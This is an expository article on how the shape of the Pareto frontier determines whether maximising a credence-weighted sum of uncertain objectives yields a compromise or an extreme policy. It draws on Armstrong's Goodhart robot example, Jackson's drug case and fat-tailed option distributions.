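# How the shape of tradeoffs between plausible objectives pushes optimizers to extremes

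## Optimising when the right objective is uncertain

An optimizer is a process that searches its options for the one that scores highest on some objective, such as a firm's profit, a patient's health or the reward signal of a machine-learning system. People are often unsure which objective is right, though textbooks usually take it as given. Moral philosophers disagree about what makes an outcome good, and an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot is partly guessing at what its users want. An optimizer can still act under this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each plausible objective and maximising the probability-weighted total.

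This procedure sometimes yields a compromise that does fairly well by every objective, and sometimes a plan that pursues one objective and abandons the others, even when the probabilities are almost equal. Which one it yields depends largely on the shape of the set of achievable outcomes. It also depends on the scale and weight of each objective, and on whether each further unit of a good adds the same amount to the score. The question comes up in multi-objective reinforcement learning (training agents by trial and error on several measures at once), the philosophy of moral uncertainty and the economics of social choice.

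### Policies, value vectors and the frontier

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a dam. Storing water over the winter secures irrigation in the summer, but a full lake is more likely to flood its shores. Suppose the programmer of the gates does not know whether irrigation or flood prevention matters to the district. "Supply the farms" and "keep the shore dry" are then *candidate objectives*, reward or utility functions that might each be the right one to optimise. A *credence* is the probability that a candidate is the right one, for example 60% for the farms and 40% for the shore, and credences sum to 1. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, such as "open the gates whenever the lake is above four metres".

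Every policy has an expected score on each candidate objective, and the list of those scores is its *value vector*. A gate rule that scores 70 on irrigation and 40 on flood safety has the value vector (70, 40). In Hayes and colleagues' formal version, the agent receives a vector of rewards at each step, with one entry per objective, and the value vector is the expected sum of these rewards, with later rewards discounted. The *achievable set* contains the value vectors of all available policies. If no gate rule yields (100, 100), that point lies outside the set.

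One value vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. For example, (70, 40) dominates (60, 40). The *Pareto frontier* is the set of achievable vectors that no other achievable vector dominates, so raising one objective from any point on it means lowering another. If (70, 40) and (50, 65) are both on the frontier, dominance gives no reason to prefer either.

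### The weighted sum

Choosing between points on the frontier takes a rule that turns each value vector into a single number. The usual rule is the *weighted sum*, also known as linear scalarization: multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights often stand for a user's preferences, as they do in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), where a single framework learns a set of driving policies for different weights. Under uncertainty about the objective, the weights are the credences. For two candidates the sum is

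p₁V₁ + p₂V₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the credences and V₁ and V₂ the policy's two scores. With 60% on the farms and 40% on the shore, (70, 40) comes to 58 and (50, 65) to 56, so the first policy wins.

A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty by probabilities and revises them on evidence, arrives at this sum by calculating a policy's expected true score. The policy's true score is V₁ if the first candidate objective is right, which has probability p₁, and V₂ if the second is right, which has probability p₂. Its expected true score is therefore p₁V₁ + p₂V₂. Under expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, an agent ought to choose an option with the highest expected score. Adding the scores makes sense only if they share a common scale, a condition that Ecoffet and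 Lehman (2020) call critical in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the corresponding result for agents that act over many steps. They were inferring an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour, which typically leaves a probability distribution over many candidate functions. An agent that will learn nothing more about which candidate is right can replace the distribution with its mean and optimise that one function as if it were certain. The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, the expected total reward is linear in the reward function, because it is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to that state. Averaging this total over the candidates therefore gives the same value as calculating it with the average reward function.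 *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the result from finite problems to compact state and action spaces, which may be continuous, provided that total returns are bounded.

### A robot on three squares

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of three squares that can move one square or stay put each turn. One candidate objective gives a reward of 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives the same reward for each turn on the right square. The centre square earns no reward under either objective. The robot has no way to find out which objective is right.

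Armstrong's robot has 50.1% credence in the left objective and no limit on its turns. The sums are easier to follow if the credences are 51% and 49%, and the robot has 100 turns and starts on the left square, which counts as its first turn.

| Policy | Turns on left | Turns on right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 100 | 0 | 51.00 |
| Switch once, halfway | 50 | 49 | 49.51 |
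| Leave for the right at once | 1 | 98 | 48.53 |
| Go back and forth constantly | 25 | 25 | 25.00 |

The average reward function gives 0.51 per turn on the left square, 0.49 on the right and 0 in the centre. The most an agent can get in 100 turns is therefore 51, which it gets by staying on the left. Switching sides halfway gives a slightly lower total, because the agent gets nothing for one turn in the centre and then 0.49 per turn instead of 0.51. Moving constantly gives a much lower total, because the agent spends half its turns in the centre.

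So a lead of two percentage points in credence gives the left square all of the robot's time. This surprises people who expect an objective with 49% credence to get 49% of the resources. Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, points out that the weight on an objective sets only the ratio at which the optimizer trades it off against the others. A comment under the essay gives the example of an optimizer with 50% on a paperclip-maximising objective and 50% on a staple-maximising one. The even split is not itself a reason to turn half of the universe into paperclips and half into staples.

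The mean reward function is the right target only for an agent that has to act on its current credences, with no more evidence to come. If the robot were going to learn after its tenth turn which objective was right, it could wait on the left until then and cross over only if necessary. It would score 100 with probability 51% and 89 with probability 49%, for an expected total of 94.6.

### The most probable objective

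The robot would behave the same way if it ignored the 49% candidate and maximised only the 51% candidate. These rules are different in general, but Armstrong gives two reasons why they agree in this example. The objectives are mutually exclusive, since a turn that scores on one scores zero on the other, and they are equally easy to satisfy, since one turn produces one unit of either.

If one objective becomes harder to satisfy, maximising the weighted sum and maximising the most probable objective can lead to different choices. If the left square pushes the robot back to the centre after every turn there, the robot can score at most 50 on the left objective, which is worth 25.5 after weighting, while leaving for the right at once still earns 48.53. The weighted sum therefore favours the right square, although the left objective is still more probable. The original set-up shows a slight version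 of this effect, because a robot that starts on the left loses a turn moving to the right. At credences of 49.8% for left and 50.2% for right, staying earns 49.80 and leaving earns 49.69, so the weighted sum favours staying, whereas maximising the most probable objective would send the robot right.

Dropping mutual exclusivity matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which. Suppose a cure scores 100, relief 90 and death −100. The doctor is uncertain about facts, but the arithmetic is the same as for uncertain objectives, because "B is the cure" and "C is the cure" are two ways of scoring each prescription. If B has a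 51% chance of being the cure, acting on the most probable hypothesis means prescribing B, for an expected score of 2. Drug A scores 90 under both hypotheses, so the doctor should clearly prescribe it, even though it is certain not to be the best drug.

Moral philosophers call the most-probable rule "My Favorite Theory", which says to follow the moral theory in which you have the most credence and disregard the rest. The rule ignores how much is at stake, and it also depends on how one counts theories. If we split the robot's left objective into two versions that disagree only about a fourth square, which the robot can never reach, and give each version 25.5%, the right objective becomes the most probable at 49%. The rule then sends the robot to the other end of the row, although nothing relevant has changed. The weighted sum is unaffected, because the two versions score every available policy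 identically and their credences still add up to 51%. Gustafsson, who defended My Favorite Theory with Torpman in 2014, rejected it in 2022 because it can also recommend sequences of actions that every theory with any credence ranks, in expectation, below an available alternative.

### Why the robot looks like a case of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law grew out of a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the popular wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. The law concerns proxies, which only approximate the true objective but which an optimizer pursues in its place. Hard optimisation tends to find the places where the proxy and the true objective diverge.

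*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimising a measure depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. When very large gaps are common enough, optimising the measure further can stop helping the goal or even harm it.

Given the robot's credences, the weighted sum equals the expected true score exactly, and no other policy has a higher expected score. The robot's behaviour still resembles a Goodhart failure, because a tiny difference in credence determines everything it does, and if the 49% objective was the right one, it has spent 100 turns earning nothing. Armstrong regards the policy as optimal and argues that an agent with either objective would endorse it beforehand. Demski is more sceptical of the general strategy, because a mixture of somewhat wrong objectives is itself a somewhat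 wrong objective. His objection doesn't apply to the robot, since the example stipulates that one of the two candidates is right and that the credences are sound. It does limit what can be concluded from the example about optimizers whose list of candidates may be incomplete.

### Extreme policies, compromises and corners

Staying on the left for all 100 turns is an *extreme policy*, meaning that it is best for one candidate objective and scores little or nothing on the other. Switching halfway is a *compromise policy* because it achieves a substantial share of the maximum score on every candidate objective. Here it scores 50 out of a possible 100 on the left objective and 49 out of a possible 98 on the right.

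A *vertex*, or corner point of the achievable set, need not be an extreme policy. In Jackson's example, drug B has the value vector (100, −100), drug C has (−100, 100) and drug A has (90, 90), where the first number is the score if B is the cure. If the doctor may also choose by lottery, the achievable set is a triangle with one drug at each corner. All three drugs are vertices, but only B and C are extreme. On a set with straight edges, some vertex always maximises the weighted sum, because the sum changes at a constant rate along an edge and so no point in the middle can beat both ends. An optimizer that chooses a vertex may therefore be choosing an excellent compromise, such as drug A.

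We can describe the shape of a frontier by comparing it with the straight line between its two ends. A *rounded* frontier bulges above the line, a *flat* one lies on it and a *dented* one sags below it. If the ends are (100, 0) and (0, 100), a frontier through (80, 80) is rounded, one through (50, 50) is flat and one through (30, 30) is dented. The technical terms "convex" and "concave" can cause mistakes because writers use either word for the same shape. The region under a rounded frontier is a convex set, while the frontier itself is the graph of a concave function.

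The doctor's frontier is rounded, with drug A far above (0, 0), the midpoint of the line from B to C. The robot's frontier is almost flat. It runs from (100, 0) to (1, 98) and dips below the straight line between those points by less than one turn, because any policy that visits both squares must cross the centre.

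## How the frontier's curvature selects a compromise or an extreme

A graph can show each policy as a point, with its score on one candidate objective, x, on the horizontal axis and its score on the other, y, on the vertical axis. With credence p in the x objective, the weighted sum of the scores is px + (1 − p)y. Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope −p/(1 − p). At a credence of 60%, the slope is −1.5, so a gain of one unit of x offsets a loss of 1.5 units of y.

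A larger weighted sum corresponds to a parallel line further from the origin. If we slide the line outwards without tilting it, the last point it touches in the achievable set has the highest weighted sum and is therefore the best policy. The credences determine only the tilt of the line, and the shape of the achievable set determines where a line with that tilt last touches the set.

Economists use the same construction for production. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) applies it to a worker who divides limited time among several tasks. The line's tilt depends on how much output a little more of each task would add, and the line touches the set of feasible task mixes at the worker's best mix.

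### Where the line comes to rest

On a rounded frontier, the line usually touches the curve between the two extremes, where the frontier and the line have the same slope. To the right of that point the frontier is steeper, so gaining another unit of x means giving up more y than the current credences justify. To the left it is shallower, so giving up a unit of x gains too little y. A small change in the credences tilts the line slightly and moves the touching point a short way along the curve.

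A flat frontier has the same slope throughout, so unless the line of equal weighted sums has exactly that slope, the best point is at one of the two ends. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) works through the simplest case, with two costs of t and 1 − t, where t can be anything from 0 to 1. Whichever cost has more than half the weight falls to zero. With equal weights, every point ties. Such ties are rare. The paper shows that, with two objectives and an achievable set of any shape, different value vectors can tie for best at only countably many weight ratios.

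On a dented frontier, the line passes the middle of the curve before it reaches the end it touches last, so an end wins whatever the credences are. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* connects this shape with options that are outstanding on one measure and ordinary on the rest. A point in the dent may still be Pareto-optimal, but no weights make it the best choice. *ParetoChat* (2026), which traces the weighted-sum method to a 1963 paper by Zadeh, gives the standard terms. A point on the frontier is *supported* if some weighted sum selects it and *unsupported* otherwise.

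*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) tested this numerically on one rounded and one dented frontier, with 10,001 points on each and 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99. On the dented frontier, the optimum was at one of the two ends for every weight, although the dent was slight. With Frommann's costs converted to scores from 0 to 1, the even compromise scored about 0.44 on both objectives, compared with 0.50 on a straight line.

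Slightly more than half of the 99 weights selected an end of the rounded frontier too. The frontier's slope runs only from −8/3 to −1/3, so a line steeper or shallower than that is not tangent to it at any point. Only weights between 25% and about 73% select a point in the interior. A rounded frontier therefore produces a compromise only when the slope set by the credences falls within the frontier's range of slopes.

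Weighted sums are still used throughout multi-objective reinforcement learning, even though they cannot select points in a dent in the frontier. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes their popularity to their simplicity and easily interpreted weights.

### A family of frontiers

A single formula produces all three shapes:

x^q + y^q = 1,

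where x and y lie between 0 and 1 and q is a positive constant. Every frontier in this family runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so either objective can score 1 if the other gets nothing. Mathematicians call these Lamé curves. *Hypergeometric Series Representations for the Perimeter of Lamé Superellipses* (2026) proves that the sign of their curvature depends only on whether q is above or below 1. The frontier is rounded for q above 1, flat at q = 1 and dented for q below 1. At q = 2 it is a quarter circle.

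We can find the optimum by matching slopes. Differentiating the equation gives the frontier a slope of −(x/y)^(q−1), and the line of equal weighted sums has slope −p/(1 − p). Setting the two equal gives

(x/y)^(q−1) = p/(1 − p),

and therefore

x/y = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(q−1)).

This ratio and the equation of the frontier together determine both scores.

For q above 1, the frontier gets steadily steeper from left to right, so the weighted sum rises to a maximum at the matching point and then falls. At q = 1, the exponent is undefined because it involves division by zero. The frontier has slope −1 everywhere, so everything goes to the more probable objective.

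For q below 1, the frontier becomes shallower from left to right, so the weighted sum falls up to the point where the slopes match and rises after it. The formula then gives the worst point on the frontier, and the optimum is the end that favours the more probable objective. With q = 0.5 and a credence of 60% in the first objective, for example, the slopes match at (0.16, 0.36), where the weighted sum is 0.24, compared with 0.60 and 0.40 at the ends.

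The table shows the optimal pair of scores (x, y) for several frontiers and credences.

| q | Frontier | p = 51% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Strongly rounded | (0.846, 0.835) | (0.892, 0.779) | (0.987, 0.475) |
| 2 | Quarter circle | (0.721, 0.693) | (0.832, 0.555) | (0.994, 0.110) |
| 1.1 | Barely rounded | (0.636, 0.427) | (0.990, 0.017) | (1.000, 0.000) |
| 1 | Flat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
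| 0.5 | Dented | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

At q = 4, the less probable objective still gets almost half of its maximum score when its credence is 10%, but at q = 1 its score is zero at any credence below 50%.

The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives an example of a matching point that is not an optimum. A designer wants a rectangular field with as much area and as little fencing as possible. A square encloses the most area for a given length of fence, so the Pareto-optimal fields are squares of every size, and their frontier is dented. With equal weights on area and fencing, setting the derivatives to zero gives a square with sides of 2. Its area is 4 and its perimeter is 8, so its weighted sum is half of 4 minus half of 8, or −2.

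Every other square scores higher. A tiny field scores almost 0 and a square with sides of 10 scores 30. The weighted sum has no maximum, so an optimizer that could choose any size would enlarge the field without limit. If the site allowed sides of at most 3, the optimizer would instead shrink the field to almost nothing.

### How strongly the choice responds to credences

The exponent 1/(q − 1) measures how sensitive the choice is to the credence odds, p/(1 − p). A 1% rise in the odds raises the ratio of scores, x/y, by about 1/(q − 1) per cent. The exponent is 1/3 at q = 4, 1 at q = 2, 10 at q = 1.1 and 100 at q = 1.01. A credence of 60% gives odds of 1.5, so the optimal ratio is the cube root of 1.5, or 1.14, at q = 4 and the tenth power of 1.5, or about 58, at q = 1.1.

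A nearly flat frontier therefore behaves almost like a flat one. At q = 1.1, the even compromise is (0.533, 0.533), only slightly better than the (0.5, 0.5) of a straight line. At a credence of 60%, the optimal policy on this frontier has a weighted sum of 0.601, compared with 0.600 for giving everything to the more probable objective, so the optimizer gains almost nothing from the small share it leaves to the other objective. On the quarter circle, the corresponding figures are 0.721 and 0.600, so compromise adds much more.

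Economists call this family of frontiers the constant elasticity of transformation form, with elasticity 1/(q − 1). Koren and colleagues, who credit the form to Powell and Gruen (1968), use it to describe how easily a worker can shift time from one task to another. The relative value of the tasks corresponds to the credence odds. If shifting time is easy, a small change in relative values produces a large change in what the worker does.

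The same exponent can appear on a flat frontier if the scoring rule is curved instead. In their example with costs of t and 1 − t, Klemenc and Scagliotti also raise each cost to a power p > 1 before taking the weighted sum. The best point then moves smoothly along the frontier as the weights change, and the ratio of the two costs equals the inverse ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/(p − 1).

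In a few problems, the optimizer divides things in proportion to the credences. On the quarter circle the exponent is 1, so the ratio of the scores equals the credence odds. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) contains another case, in which the agent picks a position on a line. One objective penalises the squared distance from 0 and the other the squared distance from 1. With weights of 60% and 40%, the best position is 0.4, and shifting one percentage point of weight between the objectives moves it by 0.01. Maximizing a weighted sum doesn't produce proportional division in general; it does here because of the shape of these particular curves.

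### A single option in the middle

Many real choices offer a few separate options instead of a smooth curve. Suppose the agent can choose (1, 0), (0, 1) or a middle option (m, m). The first two have weighted sums of p and 1 − p, while the middle option's is m at every credence. The agent therefore chooses the middle option only if m exceeds both p and 1 − p.

If the frontier is dented, with m below 0.5, the middle option can never win, because one of the two credences is always at least 0.5. If the frontier is rounded, with m above 0.5, the middle option wins unless the credences are too lopsided. At m = 0.7, for example, it wins when the credences are between 30% and 70%, but if either credence is 71%, the agent chooses an extreme.

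Jackson's doctor faces a choice of this form. Adding 100 to every score and dividing by 200 changes none of the comparisons, and gives the two risky drugs scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the safe drug (0.95, 0.95). The doctor should prescribe the safe drug unless one of the others has more than a 95% chance of being the cure.

The middle can also contain options that lean to one side. *When Goodharting is optimal* adds two squares to the robot's world. One earns 0.7 per turn on the left objective and 0.5 on the right objective, and the other earns the reverse. At a credence of 50.1% in the left objective, the robot goes to the square that leans left and stays there, because that square is worth about 0.60 per turn and the original left square only 0.501. It would choose the original left square only at credences above 62.5%.

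Abram Demski discusses a physical version in the comments under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The optimizer split evenly between paperclips and staples might look for a "stapleclip", an object that counts as both. The smallest stapleclip could be significantly larger than the smallest paperclip or staple, because it needs the essential features of both. Demski worries that the optimizer would then gamble on one product and ignore the other hypothesis.

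The middle-option rule gives the condition for this. If a stapleclip takes k times the resources of a paperclip or a staple, the resources for one unit of either product make 1/k stapleclips. Each stapleclip counts toward both objectives, so m = 1/k. With equal credences, stapleclips win if k is below 2, meaning that a stapleclip takes fewer resources than a paperclip and a staple made separately. With 60% credence on paperclips, k has to be below 1.67, and with 90% it has to be below 1.11.

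The optimizer can therefore reject stapleclips even when they are an efficient way to make both products. At k = 1.8, a stapleclip uses 10% less material than a separate paperclip and staple. But with 60% of the weight on paperclips, making stapleclips scores 0.56, while making only paperclips scores 0.60.

### More than two objectives

The threshold has the same form for any number of objectives. A policy that scores m on every objective has a weighted sum of m, because the credences add up to 1. A policy that scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the rest has a weighted sum equal to that objective's credence. The compromise therefore beats every such extreme policy if m exceeds the largest credence.

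This makes broad compromises easier to justify when there are many candidates of similar probability. With ten equally likely objectives, a policy that achieves 15% of what each could get has a weighted sum of 0.15, while a policy devoted to one objective scores 0.10. In the stapleclip example, an object that served all ten purposes would be worth making if it took less than ten times the resources of a single-purpose one. A clear favourite can reverse the result. If one objective had 20% credence, devoting everything to it would score 0.20, which beats the compromise.

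With more than two objectives, a policy can also serve most of them and drop the rest. A policy that gave nine of the ten equally likely objectives 0.20 each and the tenth nothing would score 0.18, beating the policy that gives all ten 0.15. Demski worries about this because the dropped objective could be the true one. This can happen if some outcome is good enough for many wrong objectives that their combined gain outweighs the loss on the true one. On a first analysis, Demski finds that the true objective is guaranteed consideration only if its credence is above one half.

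If every objective's scores run from 0 to 1 and the true objective has credence w, a policy that is best for the true objective has an expected score of at least w. A policy that scores 0 on the true objective has an expected score of at most 1 − w, even if it scores 1 on all the others. When w is above one half, the second policy cannot be optimal. By the same comparison, the optimal policy must score at least (2w − 1)/w on the true objective. This minimum is one third at a credence of 60% and only about 0.04 at 51%, and below one half there is no guaranteed minimum.

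These figures describe the worst case. Demski expects the leading candidates to overlap considerably, because each gained credence by agreeing with human intuitions or predicting human behaviour. In a reply, Armstrong objects that the analysis holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key feature would sharply lower the true objective, maximizing the weighted sum strongly favours preserving that feature, and the losses are likely to be limited.

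### Errors in the credences

Credences are estimates, and the frontier's curvature affects how much harm a wrong estimate does. Suppose the correct credence in the x objective is 49% and the optimizer uses 51%. On the quarter circle, it chooses (0.721, 0.693) instead of (0.693, 0.721), so each score is off by less than 0.03. At q = 1.1, the same error turns (0.427, 0.636) into (0.636, 0.427), and on a flat frontier it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0). *When Goodharting is optimal* makes the more general point that small errors have small effects on a rounded frontier but are likely to push the outcome to one end of a flat one.

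Even the mistake on the flat frontier lowers the weighted sum only slightly. Under the correct credences, the chosen policy scores 0.49 and the best available policy scores 0.51. On the quarter circle, the loss is only about 0.0006. Near the optimum of a smooth rounded frontier, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

If the y objective is the true one, the error lowers its score from 0.721 to 0.693 on the quarter circle and from 1 to 0 on the flat frontier. On the flat frontier, an error that lowers the expected score by only 0.02 can therefore reduce the score on the true objective to zero.

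If the frontier has corners, most small errors have no effect. In the version of the robot's world with two extra squares, every credence between 50% and 62.5% in the left objective leads to the same square. An error matters only if it crosses a switching point, and even then the robot moves to the next option along the frontier, which is not necessarily the far end. A robot that wrongly crosses 62.5% moves from (0.7, 0.5) to (1, 0), which reduces the right objective's score by 0.5 per turn. Flat and dented frontiers usually have only one switching point, between the two extremes. An error is harmless there if the true and estimated credences lie on the same side of that point, so an optimizer that estimates 75% when it should have estimated 80% still chooses the correct end.

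## What makes a frontier rounded, flat or dented

The exponent q in the family x^q + y^q = 1 has a simple meaning when an agent divides a budget between two objectives. Suppose the first objective receives a share s of the budget and scores s^a, while the second receives the remaining 1 − s and scores (1 − s)^a. The positive constant a describes how quickly results grow with spending. Since x = s^a and y = (1 − s)^a, the two shares are x^(1/a) and y^(1/a), and they add up to 1:

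x^(1/a) + y^(1/a) = 1.

This is the same family, with q = 1/a. If a is below 1, returns diminish and the frontier is rounded. At a = 0.5, half the budget achieves 71% of what the whole budget would, so an even split scores (0.71, 0.71). If a is 1, returns are constant and the frontier is flat, so an even split scores (0.5, 0.5). If a is above 1, specialisation brings gains, as when a surgical team gets better at an operation the more often it performs it, and the frontier is dented. At a = 2, an even split scores only (0.25, 0.25).

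For a below 1, the best division of the budget satisfies

s/(1 − s) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1−a)).

If the first objective has 60% credence, it gets 69% of the budget at a = 0.5 and 98% at a = 0.9. The favoured objective's share of the budget is always larger than its credence, and the two converge only as a approaches zero.

Start-up costs can dent a frontier even if returns diminish afterwards. Suppose each of two projects uses up 20% of the budget before it produces anything, and its score then grows with the square root of further spending. An agent that funds one project can spend 80% of the budget productively, and an agent that funds both can spend 60%. If a single fully funded project scores 1, the compromises lie on a quarter circle of radius 0.87, while the extremes stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent funds both projects at credences between about 37% and 63%, and only one otherwise.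 A comment under *When Goodharting is optimal* suggests that real frontiers often have both rounded and dented stretches.

A frontier's curvature can come from the world or from the score. A food bank's cheap suppliers might run out, so that the number of meals grows only with the square root of spending. Or every meal might cost the same, but the score might be the square root of the number of meals because the first ones go to the hungriest people. Both cases produce the same value vectors, so the optimizer makes the same choice. If output grows with the square of spending and the score with the square root of output, the exponents multiply to one, so the score is proportional to spending and the frontier is flat. A designer can therefore round a frontier by changing only the scores.

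### Objectives that help or hurt each other

Dividing a budget between two objectives assumes that resources spent on one do nothing for the other. Armstrong uses "gains from trade" for cases where one action serves both, such as visiting the two extra squares in the robot's world, which give 0.7 per turn on one objective and 0.5 on the other. Ignoring travelling time, a robot that divides its turns evenly between these squares gets 0.6 per turn on each objective, compared with 0.5 on the original left and right squares. The extra squares therefore push the middle of the frontier outwards, as a stapleclip would if it took few enough resources to make.

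*When Goodharting is optimal* also describes a world with antagonistic squares, which score positively on one objective and negatively on the other. One square earns 1.5 per turn on the left objective and −0.1 on the right, and another earns the reverse. At 50.1% credence in the left objective, the first square is worth about 0.70 per turn and the original left square about 0.50, so the robot goes to the first square, which harms the right objective. If the credence falls to 49.9%, the robot moves to the other antagonistic square and the right objective's score jumps from −0.1 to 1.5 per turn. In the world with gains from trade, the same change in credence raises that score only from 0.5 to 0.7.

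Armstrong first called the harmful kind of interaction "negative-sum" but withdrew the term after a commenter pointed out that the antagonistic squares have the larger total, 1.4 per turn against 1.2. Whether a score counts as a loss also depends on the baseline. Adding 0.1 to every score would remove all the penalties without changing the robot's behaviour, because every policy's weighted sum would rise by the same amount. The robot goes to an extreme because no square lies above the straight line between the two antagonistic ones. The penalties still matter for how bad the outcome is, especially if, as Armstrong fears, some possible futures are worse than extinction.

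In the same discussion, Armstrong distinguishes weak conflict, where raising one objective makes it harder to raise the other, from strong conflict, where raising one lowers the other. Diminishing returns reduce the effects of weak conflict but cannot resolve strong conflict.

Objectives that compete for a budget conflict only weakly. When the favoured objective already has most of the money, the last unit spent on it adds little and would do much more for the neglected one. Moving some money across therefore raises the weighted sum.

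Armstrong's example of a strong conflict is between maximising flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. Suppose the first objective counts every additional life as a gain, and the second counts it as an equal loss because every life contains some suffering. If the number of additional lives grows with the square root of the budget b, the scores are √b and −√b, and the weighted sum is

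p√b − (1 − p)√b = (2p − 1)√b.

At 51% credence in the first objective, the optimizer spends everything on creating lives, and at 49% it spends nothing on them. The diminishing returns don't affect this choice because both scores depend on the same quantity, so the value vectors stay on a straight line no matter how that quantity responds to spending.

Giving each objective its own diminishing returns produces a moderate choice, but not one that improves on today's level by both objectives. Let v be the change in population from today's level, in suitable units, and let the two scores be 1 − e^(−v) and 1 − e^v. At 60% credence in the first objective, the best v is about 0.20, which scores 0.18 on the first objective and −0.22 on the second. No value of v makes both scores positive. If the scores were linear, v and −v, the optimizer would raise v as far as it could.

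### Thin and fat tails

An agent must often pick from a list of existing options, such as charities or job candidates, rather than divide a budget. The frontier's shape then depends on how the options' qualities are distributed. niplav (2024) simulated this in *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* for projects to help wild animals, scoring each project on popularity and effectiveness.

The frontier was rounded when both qualities followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). It was dented when both followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normal and a few options score far above the rest. It looked almost straight when one quality was normal and the other lognormal. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* concludes that thin-tailed qualities favour a project that does well on both measures, such as sterilising stray dogs, while fat-tailed qualities favour a "barbell"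 strategy of choosing one or more projects that each excel on a single measure.

A comment on the EA Forum version of *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* explains the result in terms of percentiles. For example, suppose there are 10,000 options and the two qualities are independent. We should expect about one option to be in the top 1% on both qualities, because 1% of 1% is one in 10,000, and about one to be in the top 0.01% on any single quality. The first is the natural compromise and the second is an extreme. Their relative value depends on the gap between a top 1% score and a top 0.01% score.

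| Distribution of each quality | Score at the top 1% | Score at the top 0.01% | Compromise as a share of the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.72 | 63% |
| Exponential | 4.61 | 9.21 | 50% |
| Lognormal | 10.2 | 41.2 | 25% |

The exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), is the borderline case. More generally, suppose the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x^α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Among n independent options, the expected number that beat a given point (x, y) on both qualities is n·e^(−(x^α + y^α)). The frontier lies roughly where this number falls to one, which happens when

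x^α + y^α = ln n.

After rescaling, the frontier again belongs to the family x^q + y^q = 1, with q = α. Tails thinner than exponential produce a rounded frontier, and fatter tails produce a dented one. The lognormal tail is fatter than any in this family.

Hart, Rinott and Weiss (2008), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies of random games, and the vertices of random polygons*, proved a related threshold for the options that some weighted sum can select. If the two qualities are independent and have exponential or thinner tails, the expected number of such options grows without limit as the list gets longer. With fatter tails, the probability that only the two extremes can be selected approaches 1, because the option with the highest score on one quality is usually far ahead on that quality and unremarkable on the other. The straight line between the two extremes then passes well above all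 the other options.

### Does the picture depend on the axes?

niplav assumed that popularity and effectiveness cannot be converted into each other. One commenter objected that drawing them on the same chart already implies a conversion, and that different ranges for the axes would make the chart look different and change the conclusion.

Changing the units of an axis, say from thousands of animals to millions, doesn't change whether the frontier is rounded. It rescales the axis evenly, so straight lines stay straight and a dent remains a dent. The objection is right about which option looks best, though, because the weights needed to select a particular option do change.

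Uneven stretching does change the frontier's shape. Taking the logarithms of lognormal scores makes them normal and turns the dented frontier into a rounded one, although the same options remain Pareto-optimal. Part of the proof by Hart and colleagues shows that if we rescore both qualities with an increasing function that has diminishing returns, any option that could win under some weighted sum before can still win under some weighted sum afterwards. Such rescoring can also allow new compromises to win.

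The axes should therefore measure the scores of the optimizer's candidate objectives, rather than whatever is easy to measure. The tail stays fat if helping ten times as many animals is worth ten times as much, but it is thin if doing so is worth only one more step on a scale. Another comment under *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* notes that someone might even prefer moderate popularity to very high popularity, which could remove the fat tail altogether.

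According to the EA Forum comment, it may be hard to tell whether a project is at the 70th or the 99th percentile, so someone who tries to pick the best project on one measure may get one that is mediocre on that measure and irrelevant on the other. The relevant frontier for that person consists of expected scores given the available evidence, and weak evidence pulls those scores towards the average. This thins the upper tail and makes compromise more attractive than it would be if the true scores were known.

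### Independence and the number of options

Correlation between the qualities can change the frontier's shape. *Geometric extremal graphical models and coefficients of extremal dependence on block graphs* (2026) notes that the limiting shape of a large cloud of random points depends on each quality's distribution and on how the qualities' extremes are related.

If the qualities are jointly normal, the frontier is rounded unless they are perfectly correlated. *Random Convex Hulls and Extreme Value Statistics* (2009) reviews a result by Geffroy that the outer boundary of a normal sample tends towards an ellipse. In *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (2023), a firm chooses which product features to launch, and its frontier is exactly an ellipse if the features' effects on two metrics are jointly normal.

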